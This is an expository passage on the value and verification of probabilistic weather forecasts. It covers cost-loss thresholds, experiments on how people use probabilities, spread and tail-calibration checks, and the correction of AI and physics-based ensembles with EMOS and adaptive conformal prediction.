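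A forecast with a low overall score can still be valuable to some users. The Brier skill score, a common measure of probability forecasts, equals the average value for users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, ECMWF's ensemble scored only 0.06, but its value was about 0.6 for the users it helped most, those with very low ratios. The score was low because most of the users in the average would hardly ever act on such a rare event.

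Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found that whether an AI or a physics-based ensemble performs better can depend on the decision. They compared IFS-ENS with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI diffusion model, over Europe in 2021, using invented but plausible costs for heat and frost protection. The two had similar overall scores for midday temperature, though the AI ensemble was slightly more underdispersed. But at high heat thresholds ten days ahead, decisions based on the AI ensemble cost up to 9% less. For frost at 15 days, its costs ranged from 15% lower to 11% higher, depending on the temperature at which the crop died. The test covers a single year on a coarse grid and judges each model against a different reference, so the percentages may not carry over to other cases. The results are still a good reason to compare ensembles at the user's own threshold before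 choosing one.

### Where the rule is too simple

The rule minimises average expense over many occasions, but a town may face only one evacuation in a generation. Richardson replaces money with the user's own preferences. The user compares paying for protection for certain with running some chance of the full loss, and the right threshold is the chance at which the user finds the two equally acceptable. Someone who could not recover from the loss might choose a threshold of 1% where the cost-loss ratio is 2%. This method also works for losses that nobody wants to price, such as deaths, though a city council may find it hard to agree on a threshold.

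A good or bad outcome doesn't settle whether a decision based on a probability was right. Aitken and colleagues note that a cautious farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed after a worrying forecast may earn less in most years and still be better off for buying it. They recommend testing whether people who understand a forecast change their decisions, because yields in any one season depend too much on luck.

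Few users know their losses exactly. Raeth and Ludwig looked for published cost functions for weather decisions and found none, perhaps because such functions are commercially or politically sensitive. Often a rough estimate is enough. With a 10% forecast, the user only has to know whether the loss is more than ten times the cost of acting. The first harbour, which puts its loss at fifty times the cost, would still be right to act if that estimate were four times too high. Precision matters when the probability is close to the threshold, but there the two choices have about the same expected cost.

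Protection rarely prevents all damage. If some damage $R$ still occurs, the threshold becomes $C/(L-R)$, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If moving the boats prevents only 20 of the 50 in losses, the first harbour should act above 5% instead of 2%. The threshold therefore rises as a storm approaches, because there is less time to protect things.

At a 10% chance, nine out of ten protective actions turn out to be unnecessary. If each false alarm does lasting harm $F$, for instance because people ignore the next warning, the user should act when

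$$p>\frac{C+F}{L+F}$$

If $F$ equals the cost of protection, the first harbour's threshold rises from 2% to 3.9%. Ignoring a 10% chance would be justified only if false alarms did far more harm than that.

A more serious problem is that the rule ignores the option of waiting. Suppose the chance is 10% today, and tomorrow's forecast will put it at either 50% (one time in five) or zero. Moving the boats today costs 1. Waiting costs 1 only if the forecast gets worse, or 0.2 on average, so the first harbour should wait even though 10% is well above its threshold. If tomorrow's better forecast were 1% instead of zero, waiting would cost about 0.6 on average, still less than 1. But if nobody can move the boats tomorrow, waiting costs 5 on average. The simple rule is right for the last chance to act. Before then, the best response to a small probability is often an inexpensive step that keeps the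 later choice open, such as booking a crane.

### Whether people decide better with probabilities

People may not make the decision that the model identifies as best. Psychologists have tested this with a game in which players decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, ran several versions with students in Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington. Salting cost $1,000 and a frost on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 17%. Students who played well earned a little real money.

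In the first version, all the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of frost, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others got computer advice on whether to salt. LeClerc judged each decision by its expected expense, to remove the effect of luck. The table gives the results for 150 students.

| Forecast shown | Expense above the best policy, per night | Didn't salt when the chance was 17–23% | Salted when the chance was 10–16% |
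|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 51% | 30% |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 51% | 22% |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 65% | 10% |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 54% | 21% |

The students who saw probabilities made better decisions overall and trusted the forecasts more. But those who saw a percentage also took more risks just above the threshold, where salting was the right choice even though frost was unlikely. The benefit also depended on early experience, as probabilities made no significant difference for another 134 students whose first forecasts were less accurate.

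A second version of the experiment gave more worrying results for anyone who has to warn of rare events. It gave 286 students one night when the temperature might fall to 0 °F (−18 °C) or below. A special treatment cost $2,000 and the penalty was $12,000, so the threshold was again 17%. When the chance was 31%, only 29% of the students who saw the probability paid for the treatment, compared with 83% of those who saw only a forecast of 2 °F. A third group was told that the odds were 13.5 times greater than on a typical winter night, and 91% paid. However, this wording also led 41% to pay when the chance was 10% and the treatment wasn't worth it. Each student faced only one such night, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to take a small probability seriously.

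Combining the probability with advice may help. In a third version, with 354 students and a threshold of 20%, students given only the computer's advice averaged $1,050 a night in expenses. Those also given the probability averaged $991 and followed the advice more often. The best policy would have cost $920. Raising the threshold to 30% to reduce false alarms made no significant difference. Between 53% and 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, depending on the group. Evacuation orders based on a chance of a few per cent would be false far more often, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people would react to them. LeClerc also cites field data suggesting that most people who evacuate needlessly would do so again.

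*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions* reports newer experiments in which participants saw either an ordinary warning area on a map or one of five versions with probabilities. The probabilities improved understanding and trust, though colour coding caused some misunderstandings. When the warning area began at a 10% chance, people shown probabilities made fewer correct decisions to shelter at low probabilities and more at high ones, with no overall gain. When it began at around 30%, they made better decisions overall. Probabilities may therefore help most where the issuing office's warning threshold does not suit the people receiving the warning.

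*Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023) reviews this research for the Met Office and relies heavily on Ripberger and colleagues' survey of 327 studies. Nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with plain statements found that people given probabilities decided better, understood more or had more trust. This is strong evidence that the public can use probabilities, contrary to a common belief. It is also consistent with LeClerc's result for the rare cold night, because an average over many studies can hide a weakness at low probabilities.

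Mylne advises putting a number next to any verbal expression of probability and defining exactly which event it refers to. People who take a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. For rare and dangerous events, LeClerc's results suggest also stating how unusual the risk is and what action the probability would justify.

### Probabilities in use

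*Beyond the Cone* (2026) gives preliminary results from a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) survey of 78 countries. Only 43% of respondents use probabilistic forecasts in their operations, and only 56% of those, about a quarter of all respondents, have trained their users to interpret them. Fewer than half of the countries that use these forecasts mention uncertainty in public warnings. WMO sees training and communication as bigger obstacles than technology, and warns that a thousand-member ensemble can produce more information than a forecaster can process.

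Probabilities are easier to act on when the user has a specific decision to make. Offshore oil and gas operators in Western Australia use probabilities of wind and sea state to decide when to take staff off platforms, disconnect from wellheads or move vessels. Each choice has different costs, so each can have its own threshold, and WMO notes that an unlikely but severe scenario can justify spending millions of dollars. According to WMO's *Using Probabilities to Improve Tropical Cyclone Preparedness* (2026), emergency services use the same information to find out when destructive winds could first reach a community. An evacuation must be finished by then, which limits how long they can wait before starting it.

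In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly probabilities of local monsoon onset. The forecasts came from a system built by Aitken and colleagues, which blends two AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers would expect without a forecast. The AI forecasts were not sent on their own because one of the models, Google's NGCM, was overconfident, and at longer lead times the AI models did not improve on farmers' expectations.

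Humanitarian agencies use the same reasoning when they release aid on a forecast, an approach known as forecast-based financing or anticipatory action. An agency such as the Red Cross agrees in advance on a trigger, a sum of money and what the money is for. When the forecast probability passes the trigger, the agency releases the money before the disaster instead of after it. Fixing the trigger beforehand makes it harder to put off the decision until the danger is certain, when it may be too late to help. Donors have to accept some payments for disasters that never happen, about seven in ten when the money is released at a calibrated probability of 30%.

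Such payments are not entirely wasted when no flood comes, which lowers the threshold for making them. Suppose that giving a family 50 prevents 200 of flood damage, so the cost-loss ratio is 25%. If there is no flood, the family still gets perhaps 30 worth of use from the money. In the false-alarm formula, $F$ is then −30, and the threshold falls to about 12%. An ensemble with a spread 20% too small would give a true 12% chance as 7%, which is below the threshold, so the family would not be paid.

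## Checking whether the spread can be trusted

The family in the last example misses its payment because the ensemble's spread is 20% too small, and forecasters can't detect that error from a single forecast. They look for it by comparing many past forecasts with what happened. They need several checks, because an ensemble can do well on most of them and still be wrong about rare events.

### Spread against error

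In a good ensemble, spread and error match once the ensemble's size is allowed for, so the usual starting point is their ratio. Price and colleagues use this form for GenCast:

$$\text{ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}\times\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of members, and both spread and error are root-mean-square averages over many forecasts. If a ten-member ensemble has a spread of 2.9 °C and an error of 3.4 °C, the ratio of spread to error is 0.85, and correcting for ensemble size raises it to 0.89.

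The rest of the shortfall may come from bias and observation error rather than from the spread. If the forecasts are 1 °C too cold on average and the thermometers have a typical error of 1 °C, removing both effects brings the ratio to 0.98. In a real ten-member ensemble, described in *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023), the error exceeded the spread by far more than the 5% that ensemble size explains, and observation error and bias are among the other causes. Subtracting the bias first helps, but *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) shows that a correction based on a short record also shifts the ratio, even for a perfectly reliable ensemble.

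A good ratio can also hide a spread that is too wide on settled days and too narrow on unsettled ones. To check for this, forecasters group the forecasts by spread and measure the error in each group. In a perfect ensemble with many members, squared error should rise one for one with the variance of the members, giving a slope of 1. A small ensemble sometimes has a low spread only because its few members happened to land close together, which makes the slope shallower. Suppose the true spread is 2 °C on half the days and 4 °C on the other half, and the members follow a bell curve. A perfect ensemble would then show a slope of about 0.87 with 50 members and 0.54 with ten. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* found this flattening in ECMWF's forecasts for several weeks ahead by treating one member as the real weather, which makes the ensemble reliable by construction.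 A shallow slope from a small ensemble is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

### Where the outcome falls among the members

A rank histogram separates bias from spread better than the ratio does. Sort ten members from coldest to hottest, and they leave eleven slots for the observed temperature, from below all of them to above all of them. If the real weather behaves like one more member, every slot is equally likely, so 1,100 forecasts should put about 100 outcomes in each. Too little spread fills the two end slots. For bell curves, a spread 20% too small puts about 145 outcomes in each. A cold bias fills the top slots and empties the bottom ones, while too much spread fills the middle. (For forecasts issued as a smooth curve, the equivalent is called a PIT histogram.)

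A histogram can be flat because errors cancel out. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe an imaginary forecaster who blends the correct distribution with a copy of it shifted up or down at random. Each of these forecasts is wrong, but the histogram is flat. The histogram also puts a day 0.1 °C hotter than the hottest member in the same top slot as a day 5 °C hotter.

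### When the forecast was 30%, how often did it happen?

A reliability diagram checks the forecast probabilities of one event, such as the temperature passing 35 °C. It groups the forecasts by probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. Suppose the ensemble gave a 10% probability on 300 days, and the temperature passed 35 °C on 42 of them, or 14%. It also gave 80% on 50 days, and the temperature passed 35 °C on 31 of them, or 62%. The low probability was too low and the high one too high, which is typical of an overconfident ensemble.

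Small ensembles produce some of this pattern by chance. If the true probability is always either 10% or 50%, a ten-member ensemble will sometimes have six members past the threshold. Nearly all of those days are 50% days, so the event follows a "60%" forecast only about half the time, even with a perfect model. The diagram is least informative for rare events, because most forecast probabilities are near zero and few cases remain to test a forecast of 20% or 50%.

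### Scores for the whole forecast

The Brier score for forecasts of an event is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so a 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The Brier skill score compares this average with the score from always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always forecasting that frequency.

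The harbours from the previous section show how little the Brier score changes when small probabilities are wrong. Over their 100 occasions, the calibrated ensemble has a Brier skill of 0.252, and the ensemble with a spread 20% too small has 0.247. That difference would be too small to notice in practice, yet the error in spread turned a useful forecast into one that lost money for the harbour that acts when the probability exceeds 2%.

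The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which developers also use for training, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it depends on the whole distribution. In the table, a day's true temperature distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the ensembles have the right mean but different spreads. The last column shows the probability each ensemble gives to a temperature more than 6 °C above the mean. The true probability is 2.3%.

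| Ensemble spread | Average CRPS | Chance of 6 °C above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1.83 °C | 0.003% |
| 2.4 °C | 1.71 °C | 0.6% |
| 3 °C (correct) | 1.69 °C | 2.3% |
| 3.75 °C | 1.72 °C | 5.5% |
| 6 °C | 1.97 °C | 16% |

A spread 20% too small worsens the CRPS by only 1% while cutting the small probability to about a quarter. The CRPS is also better for a spread half the right size than for one double the right size. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that this holds for any shape of distribution. The logarithmic score, which depends on the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, has the opposite asymmetry for bell curves. Choosing between ensembles by CRPS alone therefore favours overconfident ones when no candidate is perfect. The tendency doesn't always show, since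 Wessel and colleagues found WeatherNext 2 well calibrated for extreme heat even though it was trained on CRPS.

A comparison that puts 50 members against 64 should use the fair CRPS described earlier, and the Brier score has a fair version too.

### Focusing a score on the extremes

The threshold-weighted CRPS scores only the part of the distribution above a chosen threshold. The easiest way to compute it is to raise every value below the threshold to the threshold itself, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. For the ten temperatures from earlier and a threshold of 35 °C, seven members become 35 °C and the other three stay at 36, 36 and 38 °C. If the city reaches 37 °C, the score is 1.27 °C. If it reaches only 32 °C, the outcome also becomes 35 °C and the score is 0.07 °C, a small penalty for the false alarm. An ensemble with no member above 35 °C would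 have scored 2 °C in the first case and 0 °C in the second.

This score keeps every day in the test, including days when nothing happened. It can't detect faults below the threshold, so the ordinary CRPS is still needed. It also uses less of the data. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a choice between a correct bell curve and a distribution with fatter tails. Tests using scores weighted towards the far tail identified the correct one less often than tests using the ordinary logarithmic score on the same number of cases.

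Proper scores, which give the true distribution the best average score, cannot guarantee that a forecast has the correct tail. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution, and they extend the proof to combinations of several scores. For rare events, forecasters have to check the probabilities directly.

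### Tail calibration

The most useful direct check is the ratio of observed to forecast exceedances:

$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of times the threshold was passed}}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of passing it}}$$

If the daily probabilities of passing 35 °C add up to 20 over 1,000 days and the temperature passes it on 30 of them, the ratio of observed to expected days is 1.5, and the ensemble has underforecast the event. The forecaster then repeats the calculation at higher thresholds to see whether the ratio moves further from 1. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide expected by observed instead, so a reader has to check which definition a paper uses.

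Allen and colleagues add a test of severity, because an ensemble can predict the right number of hot days but the wrong temperatures on those days. For each day that passed 35 °C, they check where the observed excess over 35 °C falls in the forecast's distribution of excesses. About 3 of the 30 hot days should fall in the hottest tenth of that distribution. If 9 do, the forecast's tail is too short. An ensemble is tail calibrated when it passes both tests as the threshold rises.

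An ensemble can pass checks on its average spread and still give extremes too little probability. Suppose a city's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 °C on 90% of days and 5.8 °C on the other 10%, when it is uncertain whether thunderstorms will form. The ensemble has the same spread, 3 °C, on both kinds of day. This spread matches its average error, and its 90% range contains the outcome 92% of the time. The forecast chance of a temperature at least 6 °C above the ensemble mean is also about right, at 2.3% against 2.2% observed. But temperatures at least 9 °C above the mean occur 0.62% of the time, while the ensemble gives them a probability of 0.13%, so the occurrence ratio is 4.6.

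Allen and colleagues found the same fault in real rainfall forecasts. They corrected 81,548 one-day ECMWF ensemble forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using two statistical methods. One assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. Both looked reliable overall, and the logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better. For heavy rain, though, the logistic version's tail was far too light, while the extreme value version was well calibrated, so choosing by CRPS would have meant picking the wrong version for flood warnings.

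Errors in different places can cancel out in the occurrence ratio. If the ratio is 2 on the coast and 0.5 inland, the region as a whole may look fine. Forecasters can address this by calculating the ratio separately for groups they can identify in advance, such as coast and inland, or dry and wet soil.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The forecaster mentioned earlier, who quotes the long-run frequency every day, passes most of these checks. If a city's summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 23 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, issuing that curve each morning gives a spread equal to the error and a flat rank histogram. The reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, and the occurrence ratio is 1 at every threshold, as long as the climate is steady. But because the forecast is the same every day, it can't show whether Tuesday will be hotter than Monday.

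The long-run forecast has an average CRPS of 2.26 °C, compared with 1.69 °C for a calibrated ensemble with a spread of 3 °C, and lower scores are better. Readers need both calibration and scores from a provider, because a calibrated ensemble may still be very wide and one with a good score may still be overconfident.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when disasters happened gives misleading results, even for a perfect forecast. Suppose nothing distinguishes one day from another in advance, so the perfect temperature forecast is always a bell curve with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The days that turn out hotter than 39 °C will average 40.1 °C, so the forecast mean looks 2.4 standard deviations too low. The forecast's 90% range, 28 to 38 °C, contains none of these days' temperatures.

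Testing a forecast on more extreme days makes it look worse. On days above 42 °C, the mean appears 3.3 standard deviations too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove in general that, as the cut-off rises, even an ideal mean forecast underpredicts by the same amount or more. So errors that grow with the severity of the event aren't enough to show that a model can't predict extremes. Coverage, or how often an ensemble's range contains the outcome, also falls on days that turned out extreme. Asch and colleagues found this for AI ensembles, but it would happen with a perfect ensemble too.

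Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because it rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Their simulation draws outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compares three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance, which accounts for a third of the variance. The second always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third, an "extremist", always adds 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

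| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster, yet it scores best when only the extreme cases are evaluated. It ranks last again under the weighted score, which keeps all the cases. However, that score barely separates the perfect forecaster from the long-run distribution, because little about the tail is predictable in this example.

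*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be questioned only after an extreme event also have a reason to exaggerate its probability every day, since nobody will check the days when nothing happened. Judging forecasts only after extreme events distorts the results most when the weather is hard to predict. Two days before a heatwave, most of the outcome is already settled, so the distortion is small, but ten days ahead it can rank a worse forecast above a better one.

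The remedy is to set the threshold from past data before looking at the outcomes, and then to score every forecast. Selecting cases by their forecasts is also safe, because this can be done before the outcomes are known. For example, a health service can check what happened on all the days when the ensemble gave at least a 20% chance of reaching 35 °C.

### Which record counts as the truth

All these checks compare a forecast with a record of what happened, and these records differ. ERA5 has a grid of about 31 km. ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting state for its forecasts, had a 9 km grid in 2022 and came from a newer model. Wessel and colleagues set local thresholds at the 90th percentile of past ERA5 temperatures. Of the 2022 cases that exceeded these thresholds in ERA5, only 65% also did so in the operational analysis. The share was 51% for cases that exceeded the previous record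 temperature.

The differences between ERA5 and the operational analysis are large enough to reverse rankings. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored two-day temperature forecasts from four AI ensembles, and all four had a better CRPS than IFS-ENS against ERA5. Against the operational analysis, the three trained only on ERA5 were 43–61% worse than IFS-ENS, while WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on the operational analysis, was 31% better. The choice of dataset also changes judgements about spread. Wessel and colleagues found the operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 close to calibrated against the operational analysis but strongly underdispersed against ERA5. An ensemble's spread therefore suits the dataset it was trained on, and a good spread–skill ratio against that dataset doesn't show that the spread also suits temperatures measured at weather stations.

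Mixing datasets can also mislead. Over tropical oceans, the highest monthly temperatures in the operational analysis are about one standard deviation warmer than in ERA5, so comparing that analysis with ERA5's old records produces apparent new heat records in the tropical Atlantic in almost every month of 2022. The threshold and the outcome should come from the same dataset wherever possible.

Weather stations are the best reference for a local decision because they measure the temperature people experience. But a station records one spot and a grid cell represents an area, so even a perfect forecast for the cell will differ from the station's value. Stations are also sparse in many countries. An ensemble deserves much more trust if its provider can show that it does well against both stations and more than one analysis. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that ERA5 and the operational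 analysis can share errors because both come from ECMWF's model.

### How few rare events there are

Counts of rare events are as noisy as counts of members. A 1% event happens about ten times in 1,000 forecasts, which leaves the occurrence ratio uncertain by about 30% even if the days are independent. The earlier ratio of 1.5, from 30 hot days, has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so it is only suggestive.

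The spread is even harder to check for rarer events. Suppose a forecaster wants to use events at least 3 standard deviations above the forecast mean to detect a spread that is 5% too small. With daily forecasts for one city, it would take about 10,000 days, or 28 years, to see 14 such events where the forecasts implied 8, a gap of two standard errors, whereas ECMWF replaced the first operational version of its AI ensemble after ten months.

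Pooling many places adds less independent evidence than the number of cases suggests, because one heatwave covers hundreds of grid cells. Wessel and colleagues allow for this by resampling blocks of five consecutive days, so that the days of a hot spell are sampled together. Allen and colleagues' significance tests treat each station and day as independent, although one storm brings rain to many stations. Their main finding should still hold, since the logistic forecasts failed by a wide margin. The borderline result for the extreme value version at 15 mm of rain is less certain.

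AI models need little enough computing to run on decades of past weather, which would supply more extremes, but they were trained on most of those decades. A model may do better on weather it has already learned from, so those years can't test it fairly. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* describes an international comparison of AI and physics-based models that aims to keep training and test data apart. *WP-MIP* (2026), written by the comparison's organisers, treats good results on the standard scores as necessary but not sufficient for an AI model. According to *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (2026), it is still unclear how far verification methods must change for AI. Until that is settled, a test on one or two recent years that the model wasn't trained on is better evidence than a long test that overlaps with training, even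 though the recent years contain few extremes.

### What to ask a forecast provider

- The spread-to-error ratio at each lead time, corrected for ensemble size, with the bias given separately.
- A reliability diagram for the threshold you act on, with the number of forecasts behind each point.
- The ratio of observed to forecast exceedances at that threshold and at a higher one, with an uncertainty range that allows for neighbouring days and places being hot or windy together.
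- The Brier score or CRPS over all days, compared with a long-run frequency that includes recent warming.
- The dataset used as truth, and the results against weather stations near you.
- The years tested, the model version, and confirmation that the developers didn't train on those years.

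## Correcting an ensemble with the wrong spread

An ensemble that fails these checks can still be useful, because many of its errors repeat. If its forecasts for a city are usually 1 °C too cold, forecasters can add 1 °C to the next one, and they can widen a spread that is usually too small. Most forecasting centres make such corrections, called post-processing, before they issue a forecast.

### Fitting a new mean and spread

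The standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). For temperature, it replaces the members with a bell curve whose mean and variance depend on the ensemble's own:

$$\mu=a+b\,\bar{x},\qquad \sigma^2=c+d\,s^2$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble mean and $s$ is the spread. Forecasters choose the four coefficients that would have given the lowest average CRPS over a set of past forecasts.

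Suppose that past errors in the example city give $a=1$ °C, $b=1$, $c=2$ and $d=1.2$. The ten members have a mean of 33 °C and a variance of 8.7. The corrected mean is 34 °C and the corrected variance is $2+1.2\times 8.7=12.4$, so the standard deviation rises from 2.9 °C to 3.5 °C. Under a bell curve, the chance of passing 35 °C rises from 25% to 39%, and the chance of passing 40 °C rises from 0.9% to 4.4%.

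The constant $c$ has the most effect on days when the members agree. With these coefficients, a spread of 1.5 °C grows by 45% to 2.2 °C, while a spread of 5 °C grows by only 13%. If the fitted $d$ is near zero, the ensemble's spread carried little information about the size of its errors, and the corrected forecast has almost the same width every day.

Wessel and colleagues fitted EMOS to IFS-ENS forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid cell and lead time, and applied it to 2022. It improved the CRPS of three-day temperature forecasts by 14%. In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) applied EMOS to an AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2, and reduced the CRPS of its daily maximum temperature forecasts, one to seven days ahead, from 0.96 to 0.69 °C. They scored the forecasts against ERA5, while Google had fine-tuned the model on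 ECMWF's operational analysis, so part of that gain probably comes from removing differences between the two datasets. In both papers, EMOS improved the overall score but overestimated the probability of heat records.

### One miss for nine hits

EMOS has to assume a shape for the distribution. Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for data whose behaviour changes over time. The forecaster takes the ensemble's 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the members, and adds some padding at both ends. The padding grows whenever the outcome falls outside the range and shrinks whenever it falls inside:

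$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(e-0.1)$$

where $w$ is the padding in degrees, $e$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. A miss adds $0.9\eta$ and a hit removes $0.1\eta$.

After $T$ forecasts with $m$ misses, the padding has changed by $0.9\eta m-0.1\eta(T-m)$ in total. This is zero when $T-m=9m$, so the padding stops drifting only when there are nine hits for every miss, which is what a 90% range should have. Rearranging gives the share of misses:

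$$\frac{m}{T}=0.1+\frac{w_{\text{end}}-w_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}$$

The method guarantees only that the last term shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, however the weather behaves, provided the padding stays within fixed limits.

The table follows ten invented one-day forecasts, with $\eta$ at 1 °C so that the changes are easy to see.

| Day | Ensemble's 90% range (°C) | Padding (°C) | Padded range (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Result |
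|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29–33 | 0.0 | 29.0–33.0 | 32.0 | Hit |
| 2 | 30–34 | −0.1 | 30.1–33.9 | 35.0 | Miss |
| 3 | 31–35 | 0.8 | 30.2–35.8 | 35.5 | Hit |
| 4 | 32–37 | 0.7 | 31.3–37.7 | 39.0 | Miss |
| 5 | 33–38 | 1.6 | 31.4–39.6 | 38.8 | Hit |
| 6 | 31–36 | 1.5 | 29.5–37.5 | 34.0 | Hit |
| 7 | 28–32 | 1.4 | 26.6–33.4 | 31.0 | Hit |
| 8 | 27–31 | 1.3 | 25.7–32.3 | 29.0 | Hit |
| 9 | 28–32 | 1.2 | 26.8–33.2 | 30.5 | Hit |
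| 10 | 29–33 | 1.1 | 27.9–34.1 | 33.4 | Hit |

The raw ranges missed on five days. The padded ranges missed on two, which is 20% of the days. The formula gives the same rate, since the padding ends at 1.0 °C and the intended 10% plus $1.0/10$ is 20%.

Both misses were on the hot side, but the rule also lowered the bottom of the range. The guarantee covers only the total number of misses. If all the misses are hot, the top of a 90% range could therefore have a 10% chance of being exceeded, twice the 5% a reader might assume.

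Asch and colleagues use a version that sets its step in percentiles instead of degrees. For each place, they list the past year's errors, measured by how far the outcome fell outside the ensemble's range (or inside it, as a negative number). The padding starts as the 90th percentile of that list. With their step of 0.01, a miss moves it to the 90.9th percentile and a hit to the 89.9th. The same step therefore suits both a steady tropical climate and a variable one.

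The formal guarantee for this version is loose. If we ignore the delay before each outcome is known, Gibbs and Candès' bound puts the miss rate over $T$ forecasts within $91/T$ of 10%. For three years of daily forecasts, this guarantees only a miss rate between about 2% and 18%. In practice the method does much better, probably because a year of past errors gives it a good starting point.

### Three AI models, 2022–2024

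Asch and colleagues applied the method to the operational version of GenCast, to AIFS-ENS, and to NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations for the large-scale flow with learned components. They corrected forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour rainfall, mostly five days ahead. They used 2021 to collect the first errors. They treated ERA5 as the truth, except for NeuralGCM's rain, which they compared with satellite estimates.

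In most cases, the 90% ranges contained the outcome less than 90% of the time before correction. GenCast's temperature ranges were better over the ocean than over land, NeuralGCM's were better over land, and AIFS-ENS's differed little between the two. A few ranges were too wide, such as NeuralGCM's for rain at targets below 90%. All three models did worse on extremes, meaning days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. These percentiles were mostly based on data from 1979–2018.

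The correction brought average coverage almost exactly to the target at every level tested and at lead times from 1 to 15 days. It didn't make the ranges needlessly wide, since the CRPS hardly changed and the ratio of spread to error generally improved. Asch and colleagues report coverage within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. Thirty forecasts for one town are too few to measure a miss rate that precisely, so these figures must be averages over many places, and reaching the same accuracy for a single town should take longer.

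On extreme days, average coverage improved for every model but stayed short of 90%. It improved more for temperature than for rain, where the gain was marginal. The guarantee doesn't apply to such days, because it holds only on average over time. A 90% range that missed all of the most extreme 5% of days would still meet its target if it contained 94.7% of the others. Better engineering can't fully remove this limit, because nobody can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*).

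Some of the shortfall before correction probably comes from ensemble size rather than flaws in the models, because a small ensemble samples the edges of its own distribution poorly. With the most common way of interpolating between members, the 5th-to-95th-percentile range of a perfect 25-member ensemble contains the outcome only about 83% of the time, rather than 90%. For 51 to 56 members, it does so about 87% of the time. Asch and colleagues ran AIFS-ENS with 25 members and the other two with 51 to 56.

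Using ERA5 as truth may also have put GenCast at a disadvantage. The correction greatly improved its temperature forecasts over the Andes and India. Wessel and colleagues found that the operational analysis, on which Google fine-tuned this version of GenCast, resolves mountains in more detail than ERA5 and is cooler over South Asia.

EMOS also improved calibration in this test, but by less than the conformal method. However, EMOS was at a disadvantage because it learned from only the latest 30 days, while the conformal method had a year of errors. The team ran AIFS-ENS twice a week, so EMOS had about nine of its forecasts from which to estimate four temperature coefficients at each grid point. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned EMOS might be more competitive.

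### How much of the shortfall on extremes comes from selection

Asch and colleagues picked the extreme days by their outcome, so part of the shortfall comes from the forecaster's dilemma. The table shows the size of this effect for a hypothetical city where temperatures and forecast errors both follow bell curves and the forecasts have no bias. It gives the share of outcomes inside the 90% range on the hottest 5% of days, which depends on how large the correct forecast spread is compared with the standard deviation of the climate.

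| Correct spread ÷ climate's standard deviation | Perfect ensemble | Ensemble with spread 20% too small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 38% |
| All days, for comparison | 90% | 81% |

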